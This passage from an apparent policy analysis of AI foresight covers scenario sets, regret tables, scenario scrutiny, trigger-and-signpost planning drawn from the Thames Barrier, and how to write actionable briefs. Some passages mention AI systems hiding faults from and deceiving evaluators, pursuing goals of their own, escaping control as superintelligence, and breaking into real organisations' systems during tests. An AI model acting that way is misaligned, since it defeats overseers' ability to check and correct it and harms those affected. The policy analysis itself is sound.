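A case study by the Department of Health and Social Care describes how it adapted the scenarios. The department assumed high AI capability because it saw the question for the health service as how to deploy, govern and benefit from advanced AI. It therefore used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. Its analysts compared the scenarios' effects on patients, staff, the health and care systems, and equity. They checked whether the scenarios were credible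 by interviewing clinicians, regulators, academics and others, and revised the scenarios in response.

The interviews were a sensible check, but leaving out the two slower scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, is harder to defend. A hospital would most regret spending heavily on AI in Slow Burn, where public opposition deters its use in healthcare and the systems still need people to step in. Open Frontier has frequent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A health strategy could pass the department's test and still work badly in either future.

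### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on one of the UK's six uncertainties, how capable AI becomes. It describes four possibilities and gives rough numbers for each, including the length of software task that AI could complete at least half the time by mid-2030, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

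| Trajectory | Assumption about task length | Software tasks by mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at double the 2025 figure | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30 per cent longer | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Doubles at the 2025 rate | 24 days | Computing power of chips |
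| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10 per cent faster | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

They used information up to October 2025 and concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four scenarios. The first row, in which progress stalls, is already out of date. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that by February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out, leading models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours, three times the row's figure for 2030. Progress could still stall from this higher level, and AI has improved especially fast in software, but a ministry that uses the scenario now should raise its starting point. The slowest UK scenarios are less affected because progress in them continues until 2028.

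The OECD set is useful for checking whether a policy depends on the pace of AI progress, but it would not have exposed the flaw in the profits tax. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, and the tax fails in only one of them because they differ in who owns the AI and how employers use it. Hobbs and colleagues vary the mix of abilities within each trajectory, with variants such as AI that is clever but forgetful, or capable only of digital work. These variants would matter to a ministry planning for robots in care homes, but they don't cover ownership.

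Like the UK team, Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities, but they report that the experts they consulted expected performance in 2030 in line with the two middle trajectories, while considering a wide range plausible. A minister would probably want to know that before funding a policy that makes sense only if progress stalls.

### Regret, and the probabilities nobody states

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making at RAND in the early 2000s. Analysts use computer models to test a proposed policy against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, revise it and test it again. The method's uses extend well beyond AI. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), for example, cites a British study that used it to evaluate state support for nuclear programmes. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*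 (2026) recommends it for deciding what governments should have ready for an AI emergency, and warns that without such a method governments tend to react to whichever risk is in the news.

Analysts often compare policies by their regret, the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best available policy would have achieved there. In the table below, a government chooses between light rules for AI developers, strict licensing, and building its own capacity to inspect AI systems. The scores out of 10 are invented, and the regrets are in brackets.

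| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 10 (0) | 6 (1) | 0 (9) | 9 |
| Strict licensing | 4 (6) | 6 (1) | 9 (0) | 6 |
| Inspection capacity | 8 (2) | 7 (0) | 7 (2) | 2 |

If progress is slow, light rules score highest with 10. Strict licensing scores 4, so its regret, the gap between its score and the best one, is 6. If AI takes off, strict licensing scores highest with 9, and light rules score 0, a regret of 9. Inspection capacity is never more than 2 points behind the best policy, so a government that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible would choose it.

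If the government instead gives slow progress a 90 per cent chance and the other two futures 5 per cent each, the average score for light rules is 0.90 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.3. For inspection capacity it is 0.90 × 8 + 0.05 × 7 + 0.05 × 7 = 7.9, so light rules now score higher. An official who still prefers inspection capacity must think that take-off has more than a 5 per cent chance, or that a disaster there would be worse than the scores reflect. Either view may be right, but both are open to question, and a report without probabilities leaves them unstated.

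The government can often choose without agreeing on exact probabilities. With these scores, inspection capacity beats light rules whenever take-off has more than about a 22 per cent chance, however the remaining probability is split between slow progress and steady progress. Two officials who put take-off at 30 and 60 per cent could agree to reject light rules, though they might still disagree about licensing. Foresight teams that do not want to publish probabilities could publish thresholds like this one, so that readers can see how confident they would have to be for the advice to change.

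Leaving a future out of the test gives it a probability of zero, which can also change the answer. If the analyst omits take-off, light rules rank first, with a largest regret of 1 compared with 2 for inspection capacity. If the analyst omits slow progress, strict licensing ranks first, also with a largest regret of 1. Any of the three policies can therefore rank first, depending on which futures the analyst includes. The health department had good reasons to save time by using three scenarios, but choosing them can determine the result before anyone has assessed a policy.

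The scores depend on values as well as predictions. The 2023 project included discussions with members of the public, who put safety ahead of AI capability. They might give light rules a score below 10 even if progress is slow. Two analysts who agree about what would happen in every future could therefore calculate different regrets, so anyone who publishes a table of scores should explain how they defined success.

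### Scenario scrutiny

A score of 7 for inspection capacity leaves out what the inspectors find and what anyone does about it. The AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, wants people who propose policies to fill in such details. In October 2025 it set out a method it calls scenario scrutiny, in which an author tries to write a plausible, detailed story in which the proposal makes the world better. The argument in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* can be reconstructed in four steps:

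1. A proposal for handling advanced AI is worth adopting only if it would improve matters in some plausible future.
2. If there is such a future, someone should be able to describe it step by step, with governments and companies following their own incentives.
3. Many current proposals run into difficulties when someone tries to do this.
4. Those proposals therefore need more work before anyone adopts them.

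The AI Futures Project accepts that a proposal can meet the standard set by the first premise and still be a bad idea. It compares the story to a builder's blueprint. A client would not hire a builder just for having a blueprint, but could reasonably reject one who had none.

The second premise needs the most work. Someone arguing in general terms can say that displaced workers will retrain, as they did after earlier waves of automation, without saying which jobs they will move to, whether there are enough of them, or how long it will take before AI can do those jobs too. Someone writing the story has to answer these questions. The AI Futures Project found a problem in its own plans this way while writing a scenario of how the US government should act, to accompany a promised "policy playbook". It wanted the US and China to agree on a pause, but realised that a robust agreement would need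 ways to check compliance, many of which did not yet exist, so it added a crash programme to develop them earlier in the story. Barnett's recommendation to develop ways of monitoring chips addresses the same need.

Still, the benefits of some good policies are hard to show in a story. If safety inspections prevent an accident, nothing happens, and an author may struggle to show that the inspections were the reason. Requiring everyone to follow their incentives can also mislead. One reader commented under the post that national leaders sometimes act out of pride or on a whim, and that a public insult could change American policy even if the country's interests stayed the same. The AI Futures Project lets actors depart from their interests, provided the author gives a reason.

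The third premise rests on a few examples, which the AI Futures Project admits are oversimplified. In one of them, Congress has made AI developers strictly liable for harm. An American company must then decide whether to keep using a system that speeds up its research fiftyfold but may be pursuing goals of its own, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit does little to help it decide. But the story comes from *AI 2027*, and someone more worried about criminals misusing AI could write another in which liability makes companies more careful. Advocates and critics of a policy can each choose a story that supports their view.

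The AI Futures Project replies that this is progress, because the two can now argue about which story is more plausible. It suggests asking how far the author had to depart from the most likely course of events to make the policy matter. That is a good question, but it brings back the dispute about probabilities, which writing the story may make harder to settle. People tend to judge events more likely when they can easily imagine them, so an author who has spent weeks on one future may overestimate its probability. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this danger and recommends writing several scenarios.

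A simpler safeguard is to test a proposal in stories that somebody else wrote for another purpose. Strict liability, for example, would work better in some of the UK scenarios than in others. It would probably work best in Transformation Economy, where two rich American companies supply most users and could afford to pay damages. In Open Frontier, many developers are Chinese and Western rules have little effect on them. In Slow Burn, fear of liability is already one reason adoption is slow. In Take-Off, the AI hides its faults so well that incidents look isolated, and a victim would have trouble proving what went wrong. These are quick judgements, but they give a legislator a better idea of when liability would help than a story chosen by either side could.

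### Does robust advice have to be bland?

The recommendations foresight teams draw from their scenarios are often hard to disagree with. In the 2023 report, the Government Office for Science identified three "low regret" policy areas: reducing bias in AI, improving people's AI skills and awareness, and strengthening international collaboration. The 2026 edition presents findings about AI but leaves the policies to departments. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that policymakers should consider the full range of trajectories. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which presents another five scenarios, draws lessons about where societies need more resilience.

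The advice is vague partly because a government science office that publishes a document marked "not a statement of policy" cannot easily tell ministers to license AI companies. Testing against several scenarios also favours vague advice, because such advice is hard to fail. International collaboration would help in every UK scenario if governments could get it, but cooperation has the lowest possible score in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off. A general recommendation to collaborate still passes because it doesn't specify who would agree to what. A specific proposal, such as a treaty under which the US and China inspect each other's data centres, would immediately run into the lack of cooperation in those two scenarios.

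The advice on skills also looks less robust in the newer scenarios. In 2023 the Office thought every future would be better if more people and organisations could use AI safely and effectively. In the 2026 Take-Off scenario, most people can no longer contribute much through mental work, and they approve AI recommendations they barely understand. Training might still help them spot fraud or avoid depending on a chatbot for company, but it would do far less to keep them employed or in control than the general recommendation suggests.

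Robust advice can still be specific. RAND, for example, calls for governments to build their own capacity to evaluate AI, a proposal that a finance ministry can cost and a rival department can object to. Evaluators would have useful work in all five UK scenarios, though in Take-Off the system would be good at deceiving them, and they might need access that only the US government could grant. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* suggests another way to avoid bland advice, which is for governments to choose cheap protection against the most severe futures as well as measures that are valuable in many. A tested plan for running hospitals without their computer networks might go unused in most futures, so a strict search for policies that do well in all of them could reject it, but it may still be worth paying for, just as home insurance is.

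Some decisions have no robust answer, and these are often the ones that matter most. The 2023 report lists several as trade-offs, including whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to download and adapt. In Open Frontier, such models help criminals and hostile states mount frequent cyberattacks. In Transformation Economy, better open models might have loosened two American companies' hold on the British economy. A government would therefore regret promoting open models in the first future and restricting them in the second. It can accept one of those risks now or wait for better evidence of which future is arriving. Waiting is also risky here, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

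## Tying recommendations to signs that can be observed

A government that wants more evidence before acting can decide in advance what evidence would be enough. It chooses a signpost, which is an observable indicator of which future is arriving, and a trigger, which is the value of the signpost at which an agreed action begins. For example, a finance ministry worried about mass job loss could count the office workers claiming unemployment benefit each month and start emergency payments once the count passed an agreed figure. Ministers who disagree about how likely mass job loss is could still agree to this rule. It is hard to find a signpost that changes early enough and to make sure that somebody acts when it reaches the trigger.

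### How flood planners do it

London relies on the Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates, to keep out the surges that North Sea storms push up the river. In 2002 the Environment Agency began work on a plan to protect the estuary until 2100. The planners could not tell how far the water would rise. Their central estimate for the increase in extreme water levels by 2100 was 0.9 metres, while their first guess at a worst case was 4.2 metres, which they later cut to 2.7. Upgrading or replacing the Barrier would cost between £1.6 billion and £5.3 billion, so guessing too high or too low would be expensive.

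They responded by drawing up several pathways, which in flood planning are sequences of measures rather than routes to a harm. In one of them, the Agency raises the smaller defences once the sea has risen 20 to 30 cm, rotates the Barrier's gates further than usual at 60 to 70 cm, and improves the Barrier itself at 80 to 90 cm. That pathway would cope with a rise of about 2.3 metres, but a rise of 4.2 metres would require a new barrage. The pathways don't diverge until the sea has risen more than 50 cm, so the Agency could start work without choosing between projections.

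For each measure, the planners worked out the water level at which London would need it and how long it would take to put in place. They then counted back by that lead time to find the decision point, the moment by which somebody must choose. If the sea rises faster than expected, the decision point comes sooner.

Dutch water researchers, among them Jaap Kwadijk and Marjolijn Haasnoot, developed a closely related method. They look for an adaptation tipping point, the amount of change at which a policy stops meeting its objective. An engineer can often say how much sea-level rise a dyke will withstand, even though nobody can say when the sea will reach that height. Once planners know the tipping point, they can use each new climate projection to update their estimate of the date, and add a measure or switch to another pathway beforehand. Planners used to design one plan for the most likely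 future, and such plans tend to fail when a different future arrives. In AI policy, a government could similarly ask how capable an AI system would have to be before the checks that DNA suppliers run on their customers stopped working, without trying to predict when that would happen.

The Thames planners chose ten indicators. Sea level, extreme water levels and river flows help to set the heights and dates of new defences. Others include the condition of the walls, the number of people at risk and public attitudes to flooding. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that the Agency reviews the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. The first review, summarised in its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that the estuary was changing roughly as predicted, and the Agency did not change the timing. The second, reported in *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021),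 found that the sea at Southend had risen by about 3.6 mm a year since 1990, compared with an average of 1.4 mm a year since 1911. The Agency then changed several dates, which are listed in its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning those works | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
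| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what to do about the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The Agency brought the Barrier decision forward by ten years to allow enough time for planning and approval. The chosen option is still due in 2070, and the revision was not prompted by changes in sea level. Triggers alone would not have shown that more lead time was needed. Somebody had to reopen the plan on a fixed date and check its assumptions.

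The dates may have to move again. According to 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, unnamed officials think the Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates have closed more often than expected. The 2023 plan leaves 30 years between the decision and a working replacement. If London needed all 30, a replacement for 2050 would have required a decision in 2020. The claim is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, but it illustrates how a modest error about when a measure is needed can mean that the deadline for deciding has already passed.

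The number of Barrier closures is also an indicator, but a noisy one. The Environment Agency wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year so that engineers have time for maintenance. In most years there have been five or fewer, but there were 50 in the year from mid-2013. A trigger based on a single year would have gone off then, yet in 2021 the Agency still found no statistically significant increase. The count also depends on how the operators use the Barrier. The Agency's *West London Communities Information Page* explains that they now also close it to relieve river flooding in west London, which was not its original purpose. The plan is to phase out this use by 2035, which would lower the count even if the sea did not change. Signposts for AI have both problems, because test scores fluctuate and the people who run the systems can change what they count.

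### Triggers for AI, and decisions that should not wait for them

Sarma and colleagues want planners to agree on triggers for AGI in advance. Their RAND report gives two examples: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks by themselves, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, officials would have to revise the assumptions behind any scenario in which AGI is a long way off.

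The right signpost depends on the kind of policy. Security measures should respond to capabilities that AI systems have demonstrated, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even before anyone sells it. Evaluators therefore need access to models before release. Policies on jobs can respond to effects that economists can observe, such as layoffs and changes in wages and productivity.

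Governments should build some things now, without waiting for a trigger. Technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination are useful whenever AGI arrives. Job policies also need early preparation. A government can wait for layoffs before paying out more unemployment insurance, but it should start now on the payment system, the funding, the retraining places and the benefits that workers can carry between jobs, because these take years of legislation and administration.

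The third item on the list is more contentious. Sarma and colleagues say that support for domestic AI research, talent and computing infrastructure should continue whatever anyone believes about timelines, because stopping and starting is costly and could let competitors get ahead. Those who think racing between countries is a main source of danger will object that this exempts the policy most likely to bring the danger closer from any trigger. If AI were doing more than half of AI research, subsidies for faster progress would be among the first policies to reconsider.

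Sarma and colleagues ask for explicit triggers but warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People find it hard to specify a threshold in advance, and they argue about what it means when AI crosses one. The two positions are consistent if a trigger only requires officials to reassess. Such a trigger is weaker than those in the Thames plan, where each decision point is tied to a particular set of measures.

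*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) goes further and proposes "if-then" rules for public bodies that use AI. Certain capabilities, incidents or signs of misuse would automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. Xavier offers no threshold values and has not tested the scheme. Still, automatic rules seem more workable for public bodies than in national policy. A benefits office can quickly suspend its own AI system and reverse the decision the next week if the alarm was false, while a legislature would be slow both to ban a class of models and to lift the ban.

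### The lead-time problem

Suppose a government wants a law in force before some measurable AI ability reaches a dangerous level. The ability doubles every four months, and the law takes 24 months to draft, pass and bring into effect. In that time the ability doubles 24 ÷ 4 = 6 times, which multiplies it by 2⁶ = 64. The government must therefore start when the ability is at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level. More generally:

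trigger = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, is a convenient example. If the danger level is a two-week project, or 80 working hours, the trigger for a legislature that needs two years is 80 ÷ 64 = 1.25 hours. METR's table of January 2026 put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, at one hour. The legislature should therefore have begun work around spring 2025, when the best models' time horizon was little more than an hour and few legislators would have seen a reason to hurry.

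The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's estimates have ranged from about three months for models since 2024 to about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The table gives the trigger as a rounded fraction of the danger level.

| Lead time | Doubles every 3 months | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 12 months | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
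| 24 months | 1/256 | 1/64 | 1/11 |

If a law takes 24 months to put in place, two officials who agree on the danger level could set triggers that differ by a factor of more than twenty because they fitted the trend to different years. The factor would be only about two for a measure that takes six months.

Flood planners have a much easier task. At the recent rate of 3.6 mm a year, the sea would rise about 11 cm in the 30 years between the Barrier decision and the date its replacement is due to be working, and even at triple that rate it would rise about 32 cm. Planners can therefore put a decision point fairly close to the level that worries them, and a review every five years is frequent enough. An ability that doubles every four months would grow more than 30,000-fold between two such reviews.

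Xavier suggests quarterly or semiannual reviews, which is closer to what AI requires, but the time between reviews still adds to the lead time. If officials check every six months, they may notice a crossing up to six months late. The effective lead time for the 24-month law could then reach 30 months, so the trigger must be set at about 1/181 of the danger level. With quarterly checks, it could be set at about 1/108.

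A trigger set that low will often look like a false alarm, and sometimes it will be one. If progress stalls at a tenth of the danger level, the government will have legislated against a danger that never arrived. Sarma and colleagues point out that the harms of premature regulation are real but easy to overlook. Compliance may favour large companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the research that never took place. They also think that being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be far worse than building evaluation capacity too early. That argument is stronger for inexpensive preparations such as evaluation than for restrictions on developers.

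Shortening the lead time is a better remedy than lowering the trigger. A legislature could pass the law now and leave it dormant until the trigger is reached. If activation took three months, the trigger could be set at about 60 per cent of the danger level, when far more people would see reason to worry. The legislature would have to write rules for systems that do not yet exist, and might write them badly. It could limit the damage by confining the law to powers useful in most circumstances, such as inspecting a developer or delaying a release.

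### How triggers fared in 2026

Both of RAND's example triggers ran into problems in the year the report came out. For multiweek software projects, the obvious signpost is METR's time horizon. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An 80-hour project is five times as long. If the time horizon doubled every four months, AI would reach 80 hours in about nine months, with no reliable measurements along the way. METR could build longer tasks, but to time them it would have to find skilled people to spend weeks on each one. METR was independent of the developers and open about the limits of its measurements, but it had no authority to decide anything, and the only result was a lower bound on its chart.

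Other signposts stopped being useful in the same way. Early in the year, Sarma and colleagues wrote that leading models remained well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By September, Epoch AI, which built the benchmark with funding from OpenAI, had declared the hardest tier saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

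The second trigger, AI automating more than half of AI research, depends on figures that developers produce about themselves. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. But Anthropic had also said that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May, and by that measure AI had passed 50 per cent months earlier. Sarma and colleagues do not define "substantially automated" precisely enough to settle which measure counts. Anthropic chose the definition of leading, used its own models to make the ratings and decided what to publish. METR's October assessment of the company was only a partial outside check because of Anthropic's redactions. A government that adopted this trigger would therefore rely on a company to report a figure that could lead to restrictions on it.

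A party that can rewrite its own trigger can also weaken it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Its safety policy had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a case for this, since a careful company that stops alone may only give the lead to a less careful one. Revision by itself is also no sign of bad faith. The Environment Agency revises its deadlines too, but it did so after new evidence about the water and about how long the work would take. Anthropic's condition concerns how far a pause would set the company back relative to its rivals, which has no bearing on how dangerous the model is.

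Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It took these steps after its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. The forecasters at the Metaculus workshop would have expected an incident to come before a pause.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best case for company thresholds. OpenAI's safety framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model was Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it declared that the model had crossed the threshold, and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations. The version for general use refuses advanced cyber requests,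 and only a small group of testers has access to the full capabilities. The threshold changed what OpenAI did, and the company announced the crossing even though it was unwelcome news. But OpenAI itself set the level, judged the model and chose the response. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested a pre-release version, but it reported its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began.

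The speed matters as much as who was in charge. OpenAI first treated a new model as High on 5 February 2026, about seven months before it declared Astra Critical. A legislature that started work at the first announcement and took 24 months to pass a law would finish in February 2028, about 17 months after the second announcement.

### Why an imperfect trigger may still be useful

Defenders of triggers can accept all of this and reply that a flawed trigger still forces a review. Officials who have written down "multiweek software projects" as a trigger must at some point ask whether AI can do them, and if they cannot tell, they learn that they need better tests. Sarma and colleagues take roughly this view, saying that indicators help structure assessment and give people a shared vocabulary. The Thames plan supports this view. Its most important revision so far came from a scheduled review,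 not a trigger, but there would have been little to review if the planners had not recorded their indicators, dates and lead times in 2012.

The reply depends on somebody having a duty to hold the review. The Environment Agency publishes a timetable, its findings and the reasons for its changes, so Londoners can see when a deadline moves. A company that reviews its own threshold in private doesn't have to publish any of this. A government could create that duty at little cost by requiring developers to report when a model crosses one of their own thresholds, and by naming an official who must respond in public within, say, 30 days. The official could still decide to do nothing, but would have to explain why.

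The agreement should also cover what happens if the signpost can no longer be measured reliably. Under most triggers, nothing would happen, just as if the reading were low. METR's measure reached its limit because the models had become so good, which is a poor reason to carry on as before. Officials could agree that losing a reliable measurement is enough to trigger a review. The review would then have begun in May 2026, and no one would have had to establish whether an AI system could finish an 80-hour project.

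## Writing briefs and summaries for governments

An official who receives a warning about AI still has to put a decision in front of a minister. The usual format is a policy brief, a short document that gives officials findings and options. Its recommendations are usable if an official could start carrying them out, or refuse to, without first working out what the author meant.

A usable recommendation specifies who should act, what they should do, the legal or budgetary means, the date, the cost, and the step in the risk pathway that the action addresses. Including that step lets officials see why the measure is worth taking and drop it if the step turns out not to matter. Governments often leave such details out of their own plans, as English obesity strategies did for decades.

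### Rewriting a vague recommendation

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (May 2026) is an eight-page briefing book for American policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded in 1945 by scientists from the atomic bomb project. The Federation produced it as part of a project with the Future of Life Institute. The briefing book's second recommendation is that government should track "a small set of indicators" of where AI is heading, such as how long AI systems can work alone, and tie them to decision points. Few people would disagree with this recommendation, but it doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for carrying it out.

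The table turns this into something an official could act on. The details in the right-hand column are invented, apart from the agency and the Senate bill.

| Part | Briefing book | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Government" | The US Secretary of Commerce, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Action | Track indicators and tie them to decision points | Publish four indicators every quarter; if one passes its trigger or becomes unmeasurable, report to Congress within 30 days on what the department will do |
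| Means | None given | A clause in the Senate bill to give CAISI a basis in law, and a line in the department's budget |
| Date | None given | First figures by 31 March 2028 |
| Cost | None given | $12 million a year |
| Pathway step | The gap between a change in capability and the policy response | A developer trains a dangerous model before officials know of it |

Whoever writes the right-hand column needs to know a good deal that foresight does not supply, starting with what CAISI, which evaluates AI models for the Commerce Department, has the power to demand. One of the four indicators might be the share of AI research that AI now does, a figure only the AI companies have. If CAISI cannot compel them to hand it over, the writer must either ask Congress to give CAISI that power or choose a different indicator.

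Estimating the cost requires a guess about staffing. The guess here is 25 people at $300,000 each, including overheads, or $7.5 million. Computing and new test tasks add $4.5 million, for a total of $12 million. A budget official may think this far too low, since METR would have to pay skilled people for weeks to time a single long task. But because the brief gives specific figures, the official can dispute them with its writer.

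The date is the most revealing part because it shows that the plan is too slow. The original recommendation has no date, so it could not have shown this. The American financial year begins on 1 October, and departments usually send their budget requests to the White House about a year earlier. An author writing in October 2026 has probably just missed the round for the year that starts in October 2027, and would have to persuade Congress to add the money. CAISI would then need time to hire, so even March 2028 is optimistic. By then, an ability that doubles every four months would have grown more than twentyfold. The author should therefore ask CAISI to publish by January 2027 whatever it can with its existing staff.

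An analyst has good reasons to keep recommendations vague. An outsider may get the budget calendar or the law wrong, and an official who spots the error may dismiss the whole brief. An agency that would have welcomed a general proposal for early warning may object to a precise one that gives the money to a rival. A briefing book for policymakers of every kind cannot give each of them a costed plan. But if the author leaves out the details, staff who know less about AI have to work them out. An author who cannot fill in a part could write "cost not estimated" to show the reader what is missing.

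### How two advisory reports reached their recommendations

The briefing book summarises the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026). The Federation held six roundtables in 2025 and 2026. Four covered nuclear weapons, biology, cybersecurity and military uses of AI, one covered AGI, and one covered how the risks interact. More than 300 people from government, AI companies, universities and civil society contributed to the project. The Federation says that the views are the authors' own, but the Future of Life Institute, which paid for the project, campaigns on the subject.

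The analysis treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat means who or what could cause harm, including their intent and ability to do so. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let the harm happen, and consequence means the resulting damage. The Federation uses the three terms to look for places to act, without assigning them numbers. For each group of recommendations, it states which terms they would reduce, so a reader can trace the advice back to the analysis.

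One recommendation is to expand CAISI so that it can test the most advanced models quickly and independently. Like RAND's similar proposal, it addresses the vulnerability that officials who cannot test a model must rely on the company's assurances. The recommendation has an actor, an action and a legal route, since the Federation cites a bill that senators reintroduced in February 2026, but it has no date or cost. The actor is also less settled than it first appears, because the summary at the end of the chapter leaves open whether the capacity should sit in CAISI or in a federally funded research centre, the National Security Council or one of several other bodies.

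The Federation also recommends that developers consider giving trusted defenders early access to models with dangerous abilities, because a model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, and many hospitals and utilities are slow to repair theirs. Early access would let them fix the flaws before criminals could use the same model. OpenAI took a similar step when it limited access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities. In the full report, the Federation concedes that such restrictions also delay beneficial uses, and it wants dates for reviewing them. The briefing book keeps the goal of giving defenders time but omits this drawback. An official who had read only the briefing book could meet software companies unprepared for their main objection.

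The second advisory report came from a government's own exercise. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in 2026 as *AI National Security Scenarios*.

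Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI, and three possibilities for the number of leading developers, then chose five scenarios for 2030 from the 30 resulting combinations. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI is very capable but falls short of AGI. The other three involve superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities. In one of these, two or more actors control superintelligent systems; in another, a single actor controls the only such system; and in the last, nobody controls it. They favoured extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them, so their scenarios, like the UK's, do not show how likely each future is.

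One recommendation is to keep physical and digital stores of essential knowledge. In the scenario where nobody controls the superintelligence, governments might have to shut down the internet and many data centres to contain it, and a country that kept its records only online would lose access to them. Participants in other groups reached the same idea for different reasons. Those discussing very capable AI worried that people would forget how to do work that machines had taken over. The case for archives being useful in several futures is therefore stronger than the case for most of the other recommendations. A national library could estimate the cost of the proposal, though the report does not name a library.

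Cass-Beggs and da Mota also recommend preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. They base this on the same scenario, in which it is probably too late to act once an uncontrollable system exists. The governments with authority over the leading AI companies, above all the United States and China, would have to be the main actors. Canada cannot carry out the recommendation itself, but the report gives it the smaller task of preparing the foundations of an agreement that the leading powers could join later.

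The report's weakness is that it hardly ranks its advice, so a minister with a limited budget and room for only one AI bill would still have to choose between measures. It does separate "no regrets" measures, which would help in most or all scenarios, from "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. But it then suggests that governments may need to pursue both kinds as soon as possible, because the costs are "relatively modest". It gives no cost estimates, though the measures include stockpiles and citizen defence brigades. Some measures also conflict, such as removing regulatory obstacles to speed up adoption in case progress stalls, and agreeing international limits on adoption in case progress continues.

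It is hard to tell whether the exercise influenced Canadian policy. Canada published an AI strategy in June 2026. The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, introduced a forum on the strategy by noting that it did not address security or military matters. One contribution to the forum cited the workshop's conclusion that governments must prepare now. The Privy Council Office may have used the results in unpublished work, but there is no sign of this in the public strategy.

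### Reports that inform without advising

Other bodies describe the risks and leave the decisions to governments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the abilities of general-purpose AI, its risks and ways of managing them. World leaders had asked for such a review at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel, civil-society groups and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say. They devote a chapter to risk management but state that the report "does not make specific policy recommendations".

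The United Nations has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in 2025. CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are independent of governments and companies. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and its task as recording where scientists agree and disagree. The panel published the report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. A fuller report is due in 2027, according to Inter Press Service (2026).

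Agreement between the UN report and the International AI Safety Report is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Yoshua Bengio helped lead both. He chairs the safety report, and Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded, notes that he co-chaired the UN report with the journalist Maria Ressa.

The main argument for leaving recommendations out of a report is that governments will trust it more. Governments that disagree about AI policy can still use the same facts, but a government that dislikes a recommendation has a reason to attack the evidence behind it. Scientists also have no special authority to weigh safety against growth or privacy on a country's behalf. Leaving those choices out is wise if China, India and the United States all need to accept the report.

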